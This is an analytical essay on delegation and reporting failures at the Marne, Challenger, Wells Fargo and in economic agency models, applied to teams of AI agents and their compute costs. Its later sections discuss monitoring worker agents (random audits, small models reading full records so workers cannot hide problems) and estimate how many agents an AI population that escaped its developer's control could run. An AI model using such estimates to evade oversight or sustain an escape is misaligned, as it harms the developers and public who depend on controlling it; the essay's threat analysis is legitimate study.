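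Moltke sent Hentsch to visit the armies with authority to act in his name, though the exact terms of that authority remain in dispute. In the 1920s, official historians looked for the General Staff's files on the mission and found that they "contained as good as nothing", according to Magistoria's *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020).

Hentsch reached Second Army on the evening of 8 September. Bülow told him that the fighting had burned his forces "to cinder", and they concluded that Second Army could hold if First Army withdrew eastward and closed the gap. The next morning, while Hentsch was on his way to First Army, Bülow learned that the enemy had pushed further into the gap, and he began to retreat. First Army's chief of staff told Hentsch that the British were too slow to be much of a danger and that First Army was about to turn the French flank. Hentsch answered that Second Army was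 burned to cinder and ordered a withdrawal. Neither man sent for Kluck, who was only meters away.

The retreat ended Germany's hope of a quick victory. The historian Hew Strachan called the Marne a "truly decisive battle in the Napoleonic sense" (quoted in HistoryNet). Many Germans blamed Hentsch, even though Ludendorff later stated in an order to divisional staffs that Hentsch had acted solely on Moltke's instructions (Roads to the Great War, 2024).

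Historians disagree about what went wrong at headquarters. Robert Citino thinks Moltke received more reports than he could read, and that he more or less abdicated by sending Hentsch. Holger Herwig thinks Moltke had too little information. Both may be right, because Moltke could have had too many reports overall and none about the two armies that mattered.

They also disagree about whether Moltke delegated too much. Sonnenberger thinks the German army relied too heavily on initiative and had too little control. Nobody below Moltke effectively commanded the whole right wing, where Kluck wanted to get around the entire French army and Bülow wanted to surround the part in front of him. But Hentsch's visit looks like interference from above, since a staff officer with old information overruled an army that thought it was winning. Moltke seems to have delegated the wrong decision. He could reasonably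 let Kluck fight his own battle, but he also left Hentsch, a lieutenant colonel, to decide whether to retreat, which affected both armies and was very hard to reverse. Better communications might not have saved the campaign, since First Army would have been in great danger if it had stayed after Bülow began to retreat.

### Challenger, January 1986

NASA had good telephones and a formal system of reviews, but the warning about Challenger didn't reach the people in charge of the launch. Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. Marshall's managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, and Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight.

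According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's engineers heard on the afternoon of 27 January, the day before the launch, that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C). In a teleconference that evening, they told Marshall that the rubber O-rings would seal the joints too slowly in the cold. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. After that flight, the engineer Roger Boisjoly had found "jet black" soot between the rings, a sign that gas had got past the first one. But gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and when Marshall's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he couldn't.

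George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's people then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing for a delay until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision. Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove a booster was ready to fly, but that night its managers felt they had to prove it wasn't ready, and they couldn't. At about eleven o'clock Thiokol recommended launching.

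The engineers had better evidence than they realized. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of Marshall, points out that nobody plotted damage against temperature for all 24 earlier flights. The O-rings in these joints had given trouble on all four flights below 63°F, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with trouble would include all four of the coldest is about 1 in 300.

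Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, testified that he had decided not to take the matter up to Aldrich, although his deputy had advised him to. Around 11:30 that night, just after the teleconference, Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but they didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy still thought afterward that the O-rings had been a matter for his own level and that his level had resolved it. At five in the morning, he and Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone now agreed to launch. Lucas was outside the chain of command for launches and didn't pass this on.

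Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known, which is plausible, though easy to say in hindsight. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

### How a known fault became routine

The presidential commission blamed managers at Marshall for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. *The Challenger Accident* disputes this, arguing that the managers kept quiet because they believed the joint was safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct, but in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* she says she "found something completely different" in the original documents, an organization that consistently followed its own procedures.

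Vaughan's explanation is the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the standard as normal. In *System Effects*, she writes that the engineers at NASA and Thiokol were working on an experimental vehicle that had problems with many of its parts on every flight. A flight with damaged O-rings might be followed by one with little or no damage, which suggested that they had fixed the problem. Some damage was worse than they had predicted, but the circumstances were so unusual that they didn't expect it to happen again. Eventually damage became so common that they took it as a sign that the joint was working as predicted. They judged the risk acceptable each time, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment.

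This change of view also removed the problem from NASA's reporting system. Marshall's managers no longer classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so they didn't log it and Aldrich received no anomaly reports about it. After worse damage in 1985, Mulloy formally barred further flights until the problem was resolved, then waived the bar six times in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the bar or the waivers. On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, a Marshall report listed the problem as "closed" because Thiokol had a plan to improve the seals. A Marshall director had earlier asked Thiokol to reduce the number of open problems.

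NASA had four levels of review that might have caught the mistake, but senior reviewers depended on the project teams for data and analysis, so each level tended to approve what the level below had concluded. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because the organization's structure hid the danger without anybody intending it. As in Sah and Stiglitz's model, extra reviews are of little use when all the reviewers make the same mistake.

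Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on the erosion in August 1985. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require action before the next flight. But according to *The Challenger Accident*, Marshall had apparently told Thiokol to delete a sentence from its conclusions saying that cold made the sealing problem worse, so headquarters did not hear about the effect of cold.

Three faults contributed to the Challenger disaster. Over several years, engineers and managers stopped seeing the O-ring damage as unusual. On the last night, Thiokol's engineers saw the danger, but Marshall's managers didn't pass the warning to Aldrich. When they told Lucas, they softened the warning by describing the matter as settled. Similar faults occurred at the Marne. First Army's staff took the British advance lightly because the British had been slow before, and armies in battle didn't send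 reports. Hentsch told First Army that Bülow's troops were exhausted, but not that Bülow had thought they could hold if First Army closed the gap.

A rule that managers must report everything they consider serious would help with the last two faults but not the first, because managers who consider a problem routine would follow the rule and still not report it.

### Lists, thresholds and trusted observers

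An army can list what subordinates must report, so that it depends less on what they think is worth reporting. American commanders set "critical information requirements", the facts about the enemy and their own forces that they need for a particular decision. Moltke could have told his armies to report any gap between them of more than ten kilometers. Such lists work only for what their authors foresee. NASA's launch rules required managers to discuss bad weather in the area where ships would recover the boosters, so Mulloy telephoned Aldrich that night about possibly losing some parachutes. The rules didn't cover the temperature of the joints, so he didn't mention the seals, whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

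Builder, Bankes and Nordin, who studied command for the research organization RAND, suggest a broader rule, which limits the essential messages between commanders and subordinates to those that share, check or change the commander's idea of the operation. Under this rule, subordinates should report whatever shows that the idea is wrong, including things nobody thought to list. The rule saves a lot of reporting, but it works only if everyone understands the commander's idea in the same way, and Kluck and Bülow didn't at the Marne.

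Thresholds leave less to interpretation, provided they stay fixed. Taylor's assistant compared results with past averages or set standards, but comparisons with the past can loosen over time, as Challenger shows. If O-ring damage only has to be no worse than before, each bad flight makes it easier for the next to pass, whereas a rule that gas must never get past an O-ring is as strict after 20 flights as after one. In late 1985 Mulloy was describing new damage to headquarters as "within previously accepted experience".

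A strict threshold sends many harmless cases to the top. Every shuttle flight had faults, so NASA's top managers could have spent all their time on small ones. The Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making* describes a similar problem in the armed forces, where colonels now make decisions that belong to captains and units lose time waiting for approval. After Challenger, NASA recorded all anomalies to track them over time. But investigators of the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found reporting systems so overburdened that they obscured signs of danger. Before that loss, NASA had come to accept damage from insulating foam hitting the shuttle.

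A commander who doubts the reports can send someone to look. Van Creveld called this a "directed telescope", and *The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985) describes how Napoleon used it. Napoleon found that routine reports lacked detail, contained little about morale and were sometimes biased, so he kept a group of trusted aides who bypassed the chain of command. He told one of them to visit a corps and report on its commander, infantry, artillery, supplies, hospitals and the rumors going around. These aides had to observe precisely, understand what Napoleon wanted, and tell important facts from unimportant ones.

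The directed telescope is the best of these remedies for a fault that people on the spot have stopped noticing, because the observer hasn't had time to get used to it. But it takes some of the commander's best officers, and they can visit only a few places. Hentsch's mission as such an observer shows what else can go wrong. After two days of silence, Moltke sent only Hentsch to five armies, with power to make decisions as well as observe. Hentsch then described the armies to one another from information that was out of date or incomplete.

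An observer also needs independence. NASA's safety staff got their money and authority from the organization they were checking, while an outside safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally. Neither was likely to hear about a problem unless engineers had already called it serious. After the Columbia accident, NASA created a center to re-examine recurring problems that engineers had judged harmless. Vaughan doubted whether it would have enough influence to overturn judgments that had stood for years. Most of those judgments are probably correct, so the center must do a lot of skilled work to find the few that aren't.

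### What a lead agent can read

In a team of AI agents, a lead agent divides the work among worker agents and combines their results. Such a team avoids many of Moltke's difficulties, because messages arrive almost instantly and a developer can store everything the workers write. The lead can check the original record at any time, though reading all of it would take a lot of compute.

Suppose 1,000 workers each write 50,000 tokens, for a total of 50 million. If each sends the lead a summary of 500 tokens, the lead receives 500,000 tokens, or 1 percent of what the workers wrote. The workers choose that 1 percent, but each has seen only about a thousandth of the work, so none is well placed to know what matters to the whole.

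For example, each worker might check one of a company's suppliers, and five of them might find that the same little-known investor has recently bought a stake. Each of the five considers this a minor detail and has perhaps a 10 percent chance of including it in the summary. The lead then has a 41 percent chance of seeing at least one mention, but a single mention means little. The chance that the lead sees two or more, and so might notice a pattern, is only 8 percent. None of the workers has made a mistake. Similarly, Kluck and Bülow each knew where his own army was, but only someone who knew both positions could see the gap.

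The lead could read everything instead. This roughly doubles total compute if the lead is the same size as the workers. If the lead is a model ten times as large, which the team meant to use sparingly, total compute rises elevenfold. The lead may also be unable to take in all 50 million tokens at once. If it can hold only one million, it has to read them in fifty parts and take notes on each, so it must still decide what to keep before it has seen the rest.

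A developer has options that use less compute, some of which armies never had. A small model with a tenth of the workers' parameters could read all 50 million tokens for about 10 percent more compute, and look for anything on a list. Because the small model would read the original record, a worker couldn't hide or soften a problem just by leaving it out of the summary. But the small model could easily miss a danger that nobody had thought to list, which was also the weakness of NASA's launch rules.

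The lead could also use a directed telescope by reading the full records of 20 of the 1,000 workers, chosen at random. If 100 workers have drifted into the same bad habit, the sample has an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only five have, the chance is about 10 percent. Random checks are therefore likely to find a fault that has become common, like the O-ring damage, but will probably miss a rare one.

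Any alarm that calls for expensive reasoning also uses compute when it is wrong. In the earlier example of 300,000 agents, expensive reasoning costs a hundred times as much as ordinary reasoning. Suppose that 10 steps in every 10,000 deserve it. A sensitive alarm might catch nine of them and wrongly flag 5 percent of the other steps, while a stricter one catches six and wrongly flags 0.5 percent. Ignoring the cost of running the alarm itself, the results are:

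| Alarm | Important steps caught, of 10 | Steps flagged, of 10,000 | Agents that can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 10 | about 273,000 |
| Sensitive | 9 | 509 | about 50,000 |
| Strict | 6 | 56 | about 193,000 |

The sensitive alarm triggers compute-heavy reasoning on about fifty times as many steps as need it. So even if important decisions are very rare, scarce compute can severely limit an AI population when the agents are bad at recognizing them. The stricter alarm allows almost four times as many agents but misses 40% of important steps. A developer short of compute would be tempted to choose it, much as Marshall was tempted to close its open problems, because the savings are immediate and the missed warnings may go unnoticed for a long time.

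## Whether subordinates act on the aims set above them

Fixed thresholds and lists of facts to report don't help much if subordinates have reasons to hide what they know. A division manager who wants a bigger division may exaggerate its prospects, and head office may not know the business well enough to tell. This is the agency problem, which arises only when a subordinate's aims differ from the superior's and the superior can't see everything the subordinate knows or does. Head office wouldn't need to check on a manager who wanted exactly what it wanted, and it could correct any other manager if it could see everything.

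Nearly every organization has some agency problem but delegates anyway. Economists have worked out some of the conditions under which this makes sense.

### How intentions weaken on the way down

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) measured control by the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. When orders pass through several layers, the fractions multiply. If each of four layers carries out 90 percent of the intention it receives, the chief gets $0.9^4$, or about 66 percent, of what she wanted.

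van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote Williamson's reasoning at length. One reason for the loss is that people change messages as they pass them on. Williamson cited the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had eighteen people copy a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and ended up with a recognizable cat. The other reason is the chief's limited attention. If she was already fully occupied before the organization grew, she can learn about its new parts only by knowing less about the old ones, and her instructions to each part become less detailed. Williamson pointed out that control would weaken in these ways even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' aims, and more so if they didn't.

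Cutting layers helps only if superiors can handle more subordinates. With a span of control of eight, a chief needs four layers below her to reach 4,096 people at the bottom. With a span of sixteen she needs three, and if control is 90 percent at each layer, her overall control rises from 66 to 73 percent. But each superior now has half as much time for each subordinate. If that lowers control at each layer below about 87 percent, the flatter organization follows the chief's intentions less closely than the taller one.

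Williamson concluded that this limits the size of firms, but the economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that extra layers need not limit it if employees can't tell when their superiors are checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this holds only under bold extra assumptions. Surprise checks also do more to prevent laziness than misunderstanding, since an honest employee who receives a garbled order will carry it out wrongly whether or not anyone is watching.

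The 90 percent is an assumption, though, and the multiplication leaves out subordinates who correct mistakes. An officer who knows the commander's intent may realize that a garbled order makes no sense. Shared training in armies also helps subordinates catch such errors.

### Who really decides

A superior with the final say may still decide very little. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". For example, company directors who take no interest in the annual report until it reaches them usually have to approve it as it stands.

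In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out what several possible projects are worth. If the superior succeeds, she chooses the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his own favorite and she accepts it, because she might do much worse by choosing blindly. He then has real authority, although she could have overruled him. But he works less the more often she investigates, because his work then matters less.

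Some invented numbers show how this can make it worthwhile for a superior to know less. Suppose her favorite project is worth 1 to her and the subordinate's favorite is worth 0.8. Suppose also that his chance of finding out what the projects are worth is one minus hers, because he works less when she is more likely to ignore him. If she investigates enough to succeed 60 percent of the time, she can expect

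$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 0.73$$

If she succeeds only 20 percent of the time, she can expect

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.71$$

She loses almost nothing and has far more time for other things. But if the subordinate's favorite project is worth only 0.3 to her, the same change cuts her expected gain from 0.65 to 0.39. Delegation still works in the first case, despite the agency problem, because his favorite project is fairly good for her.

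Aghion and Tirole found that some managerial overload, which Taylor wanted to relieve, is useful because subordinates put in more effort when they know their superior is too busy to overrule them often. An urgent deadline has a similar effect. A superior can also encourage effort by gaining a reputation for intervening only in important matters.

The model also implies that a superior should tend to delegate decisions that matter little to her and a lot to the subordinate, and those on which she can trust him. She should keep decisions on which his preferred choice would hurt other parts of the organization, and those she already understands well from experience. Aghion and Tirole note that companies have traditionally kept long-term investment, advertising and bargaining with unions at the center, while often leaving manufacturing and purchasing to the divisions. General Motors divided its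 decisions similarly.

When superiors reserve a decision for themselves, they can also end up with less information about it. A subordinate whose aims differ a good deal from his superior's may hide facts that would help her investigate, because she might use them to overrule him. He would not have that reason to hide them if the decision were his. So if an organization asks its people to escalate important matters, its leaders may hear less about the ones on which their subordinates disagree with them.

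### When to let a biased subordinate decide

A superior could ask the subordinate for advice and then decide, instead of delegating. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that delegating to a better-informed subordinate is preferable unless the conflict between their aims is large relative to the superior's uncertainty.

For example, suppose head office must set a branch's budget between zero and $1 million. The right figure is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and only the branch manager knows it. The manager always wants $b$ million dollars more than the right figure. Head office's loss is the square of the difference between the budget and the right figure, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

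If head office delegates, the budget is always too high by $b$, and the loss is $b^2$. If it decides without knowing which budget is best, its best choice is the middle of the range, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Asking for advice helps less than one might expect. With $b = 0.1$, a manager who expected head office to believe his figure would add $100,000 to it. If head office subtracted $100,000 to correct for this, he would add $200,000. He therefore can't credibly report an exact figure, but he can credibly say whether the right budget is below or above $300,000. Head office would respond with $150,000 or $650,000, the middle of the range he has indicated. A manager whose branch should get exactly $300,000 would like $400,000, which is equally far from both, so he has nothing to gain by lying. With a lower figure he prefers the smaller budget, and with a higher one the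 larger. The average loss is

$$\frac{0.3^3 + 0.7^3}{12} \approx 0.031$$

which is three times the loss from delegating. With $b = 0.3$, even this rough message stops being credible, because every manager would say "above". Head office then learns nothing by asking.

| Arrangement | Loss at $b = 0.1$ | Loss at $b = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| The manager decides | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Head office asks, then decides | 0.031 | 0.083 |
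| Head office decides in ignorance | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The manager decides, up to a limit of $1 - b$ | 0.009 | 0.054 |

If head office must either delegate completely or keep the decision, it should delegate at $b = 0.1$ and keep the decision at $b = 0.3$. The threshold is about 0.29, so in this example a manager who wants nearly $290,000 too much is still a better choice than an uninformed head office.

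The last row shows a compromise for $b = 0.3$, in which head office lets the manager spend what he likes up to $700,000. He still overspends when the right budget is small, but he can't when it is near the top of the range. This cuts the loss to 0.054, so even with a badly biased subordinate, head office does better by delegating within a limit than by keeping the decision. Head office can choose an effective limit only because it knows that the manager always errs upward.

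Dessein found that keeping a veto, which seems like a similar safeguard, typically makes the superior worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme. A subordinate who expects a veto shapes his proposals to get past it, so they reflect less of what he knows. This is a reason to be cautious about second approvals, besides the delay they cause. They looked better in Sah and Stiglitz's calculations because the reviewers there were fallible but had no aims of their own.

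Dessein's result depends on the subordinate already knowing more than the superior. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2016), the expert chooses what to learn. He learns only what serves his own interests if he will make the decision himself, but if he has to persuade someone else, he also learns about that person's interests, which reduces the conflict between them when he gives advice. Delegation therefore looks best when subordinates learn what they need through their ordinary work, as the branch manager does.

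### Wells Fargo's sales targets

The agency problem did serious damage at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks. Under pressure to sell, thousands of employees opened perhaps as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers had never authorized. The bank agreed in 2016 to pay $185 million to settle regulators' investigations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*.

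In Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), the bank's independent directors blamed improper sales practices on the combination of sales targets and a decentralized structure. Head office told its businesses to "run it like you own it" and let them have their own risk and personnel staff. Carrie Tolstedt led one of these businesses, the Community Bank, which ran the branches. Its leaders set yearly sales targets that people in the bank called "50/50 plans", because only half the regions were expected to meet them. Employees who fell short risked criticism or dismissal, and in the worst areas senior managers phoned their subordinates several times a day to check on sales. Some bankers moved customers' money into new accounts without permission to make the accounts appear to be in use.

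In 2004 Tolstedt warned John Stumpf, later the chief executive, in writing that rewarding bankers for daily sales alone would be asking for trouble. That year, an internal investigator reported that cases of employees manipulating sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The share of new checking and savings accounts that customers funded with more than a trivial sum fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to less than 80 percent in 2012.

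Stumpf learned in late 2013 that the Community Bank had dismissed about 1 percent of its workforce for sales violations. He took this as good news because it seemed to mean that the other 99 percent were honest. But the figure covered only people the bank had caught, and the bank was dismissing about that many every year. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals across the Community Bank, and managers gave it a figure of 230. The board first heard the real total, about 5,300 over five years, when the bank settled with regulators in September 2016.

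Head office staff were badly placed to find this out. According to Wells Fargo, the risk managers in each business answered mainly to the head of that business, and the bank's chief risk officer depended on the Community Bank's own risk officer for information. The personnel, legal and audit departments had plenty of evidence, but they looked at complaints and lawsuits one at a time.

Delegation was only part of the problem. Head office controlled Tolstedt too loosely, but she and her managers controlled the branches tightly and by the wrong measure of success. A banker who knew that a customer didn't need a third account was still under pressure to sell one. Regional managers who told the Community Bank's leaders that the targets were too high had little success.

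The account comes from directors investigating their own bank. Writing in Fortune, Bloxham (2017, *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*) complained that the directors had, with minor exceptions, ignored the board's central role. They did admit, though, that the bank should have centralized risk management sooner and that they should have pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed. The directors thought she and her risk officer had probably withheld information to deal with the problem their own way, not to encourage misconduct. If so, the two behaved much like the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model who withholds information to avoid being overruled.

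Wells Fargo dropped its branch sales targets and moved 4,100 risk employees from its businesses to the central risk organization in 2016. The quality of new accounts had begun to recover in 2013, when the targets started to grow more slowly and head office paid more attention to the problem. This suggests that reorganizing the risk staff wasn't the only thing that mattered, but the changes overlap too much to separate their effects.

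### Procurement officers in Punjab

A field experiment in Pakistan is better evidence because the researchers chose at random who received more authority. Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat reported it in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021). They worked with the government of Punjab province and 600 officials who bought ordinary supplies, such as paper and printer toner, for public offices in 26 districts. Government auditors had to approve the purchases, a rule meant to stop officials from wasting or stealing public money.

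The researchers randomly assigned the officers to receive more autonomy, performance pay, both or neither. Officers with more autonomy got cash for small purchases they could make without advance approval, and the government limited the paperwork auditors could demand. Officers with performance pay could earn a bonus of up to two months' salary for getting good value for money. To compare prices fairly, the researchers collected detailed descriptions of each officer's purchases.

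Autonomy alone lowered prices by 9 percent without lowering quality. Performance pay had little effect on average. Both effects depended heavily on the auditor in charge. Autonomy helped most where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year, and performance pay helped only where the auditor did not. This makes sense if delays push up prices, for example because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for their money, and if a bonus can't help an officer who can't get a purchase approved.

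Auditors, like officers, could serve the public badly, but the government had set up its controls as if only the officers had aims of their own. When both groups serve the public badly, shifting authority between them changes whose faults matter more. Where the auditor was causing long delays, the government gained by giving the officers more authority, whatever their faults.

This doesn't mean Wells Fargo should have trusted its branches more while keeping the same targets. The Punjab researchers could check what a ream of paper cost and whether it was any good, while Wells Fargo counted accounts, which bankers could invent. Buying paper is also a small, repetitive decision, and an overpriced order does limited harm. The experiment is strong evidence for delegating operational decisions of this kind, but weak evidence about strategic ones.

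### Superiors who won't let go

Superiors also have aims of their own, which may include keeping authority for its own sake. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a laboratory game. One player started with the right to choose a project and could hand that right to another. Each then chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which set their percentage chance of learning what the projects were worth. Effort cost money, and the players preferred different projects.

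In the versions of the game where delegating would have raised their expected earnings, the superiors delegated only about 40 percent of the time. Their predictions of how hard the subordinate would work were quite reasonable, and those predictions implied that delegating would earn them more in a clear majority of cases. Excessive pessimism about the subordinate therefore does not fully explain why they delegated so rarely.

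Superiors' dislike of being overruled seems to explain much of this. Some superiors delegated, learned what the projects were worth, and then saw the other player choose a different project. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than superiors who had earned the same amount without learning what they had missed. Superiors also delegated more in a version where nobody could overrule them, even though delegation was less profitable there.

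Fehr and colleagues also found that players with authority worked harder than was profitable, while between 30 and 50 percent of those without it made no effort, though a small effort was almost always worthwhile. People in real jobs also work for promotion, out of habit and from professional pride, so the share who give up completely is probably lower outside the laboratory. But the results suggest that when an organization centralizes too much, part of the reason may be that superiors like having authority. Some superiors have the opposite fault, as Stumpf did when he let Tolstedt keep her authority long after others had begun to doubt her.

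### What shared aims would fix

If everyone in an organization wanted the same results, several of these failures would disappear. The branch manager would report the right budget, so head office would lose nothing whether it took his advice or let him decide. Tolstedt would have told the board about the dismissals. Auditors would approve good purchases promptly, and superiors would hand over a decision whenever someone else could make it better. The German generals who exceeded their orders out of ambition and rivalry would have had no reason to do so.

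However, subordinates can follow a target faithfully and still undermine the results it was meant to produce, as many Wells Fargo bankers did with their sales target. Even loyal employees who want those results can do the same damage if they know only the target, so subordinates also need to know what the target is for and be free to depart from it when it stops serving that purpose.

Even if subordinates shared their chief's aims, the losses from ignorance and misunderstanding would remain. Suppose that half of the 10 percent lost at each layer in Williamson's example comes from differing aims and half from garbled messages. With shared aims, each layer would carry out 95 percent of what it received, and four layers would still lose about 19 percent of the chief's intention. The Israeli brigades that fired on their own side in 1956 wanted the same victory. NASA's managers didn't want to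 lose a shuttle, and most believed that the O-rings were safe. AI copies could fail in these ways even if they make loyal subordinates.

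## Whether a costly planner with cheap workers saves compute

When subordinates misunderstand an order, somebody has to notice and correct the work. An AI population would need compute for this, and also for checking work that turns out to be fine. Using workers that reason with less compute therefore saves less overall than their own compute use suggests.

### A formula for the saving

The earlier formula for the size of an AI population left out checking and rework. Count a cheap step as one unit of compute, and suppose that checking and redoing work adds $v$ units for every step. If a share $f$ of the steps is costly and each takes $k$ units, because of a larger model, longer reasoning or both, the average step takes $1 + f(k-1) + v$ units. An AI that used costly reasoning throughout would need $k$ units per step, so the mixture cuts the compute bill by a factor of

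$$S = \frac{k}{1 + f(k-1) + v}$$

With $k = 20$ and $f$ at 5 percent, $S$ is 10.3 if no steps are checked or redone. $S$ falls to 5.1 if $v$ is 2, which might mean that the cheap agents do two extra steps for every useful one, or that the costly model checks one step in ten.

However cheap the cheap steps become, the saving can't exceed $1/f$, because the costly steps alone take $fk$ units. For $k = 20$:

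| Share of costly steps | Saving at $v = 0$ | Saving at $v = 2$ | Saving at $v = 5$ | Upper limit, $1/f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 20 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2 |

If only 1 percent of steps need a lot of compute, the saving depends mostly on how much checking and rework the other 99 percent need. If half of all steps need a lot of compute, the checking hardly matters because there was little to save.

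Extra planning can also save more compute than it uses. Raising $f$ from 5 to 10 percent adds 0.95 units to the average step. If the better plans cut $v$ from 2 to 0.5, the saving still rises from 5.1 to 5.9.

All of this assumes that a compute-heavy planner with lighter workers performs as well as compute-heavy reasoning throughout. That assumption is doubtful, and only experiments can settle whether it holds.

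### What the saving could mean for the number of agents

Li and Bye estimated the AI population from projected shipments, from 2025 through 2027, of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component that limits how many advanced AI chips manufacturers can produce. They converted the memory into a number of chips and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. According to the summary on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, the result is 33 million to 171 million agents using frontier models, the most capable ones available. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. Dividing 1.9 billion by the range for frontier models gives a $k$ of roughly 11 to 58.

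With the frontier model at 5 percent of steps, the formula gives these populations:

| Arrangement | If $k$ is about 11 | If $k$ is about 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model at every step | 171 million | 33 million |
| Mixture, $v = 2$ | about 540 million | about 330 million |
| Mixture, $v = 0$ | about 1.3 billion | about 500 million |
| Cheap model at every step | 1.9 billion | 1.9 billion |

The mixture with $v = 2$ supports about three times as many agents as the frontier model alone in one case and ten times as many in the other. But the values of $k$ are rough, because Epoch AI worked from a mix of serving benchmarks and hourly costs, and a frontier agent and a cheap agent may not work at the same pace.

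Prices are also falling quickly. Epoch AI found that on five benchmarks covering math, science and games of skill, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a step that now costs 20 times as much as a cheap one would fall to the cheap step's current price in about 14 months, and an AI population could then afford to use today's best reasoning for every step. But companies and governments trying to stop a dangerous AI population would also have better models by then, so if it had to outthink them, it would still need whatever reasoning was expensive at the time.

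Cheaper tokens haven't ended the shortage. Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year while the capacity to supply them was growing 3.4-fold, and expected a shortage to push everyday users toward smaller, cheaper models. These estimates are very uncertain, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large the models being used are.

An AI population that had escaped its developer's control would also have only part of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, even OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If the escaped population got 1 percent of the chips in Li and Bye's projection, it could run 330,000 to 1.7 million frontier agents, or about 3 to 5 million agents with the mixture at $v = 2$. The mixture would matter more to such a population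 than to a large company, which can buy more chips.

Doubling the number of agents doesn't necessarily double the work they get done. In a July 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argued that even millions of automated researchers might be limited by how well they could divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

### Cheap scouts and cheap builders

The largest test of this kind of mixture used ProgramBench, a set of 200 programming tasks. In each task, an AI agent gets a program and its documentation. The agent can run the program but can't read its code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests score the copy. The originals range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg.

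In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) gave these tasks to teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The lead was usually Sol, the strongest of the three versions. The workers were either more copies of Sol or copies of Luna, the cheapest. Sol's tokens cost 17 to 20 times as much as Luna's, so $k$ was close to the 20 in the example above.

The researchers told the lead to use its workers for only one stage of the job. Planning workers explored the original program and reported on it, implementation workers wrote code, and verification workers tested the result. The lead did everything else. When the lead could keep working while its workers ran, the results were:

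| Arrangement | Average score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sol alone | 0.577 | $0.38 |
| Sol with Luna for planning | 0.605 | $0.50 |
| Sol with Luna for implementation | 0.563 | $0.45 |
| Sol with Luna for verification | 0.581 | $0.48 |
| Sol with more Sols for planning | 0.636 | $1.24 |
| Luna alone | 0.374 | $0.01 |

Luna planners gave the team 47.5 percent of the improvement that Sol planners did, for 13.9 percent of the added cost. With Luna implementers, the team cost more than Sol alone and performed slightly worse.

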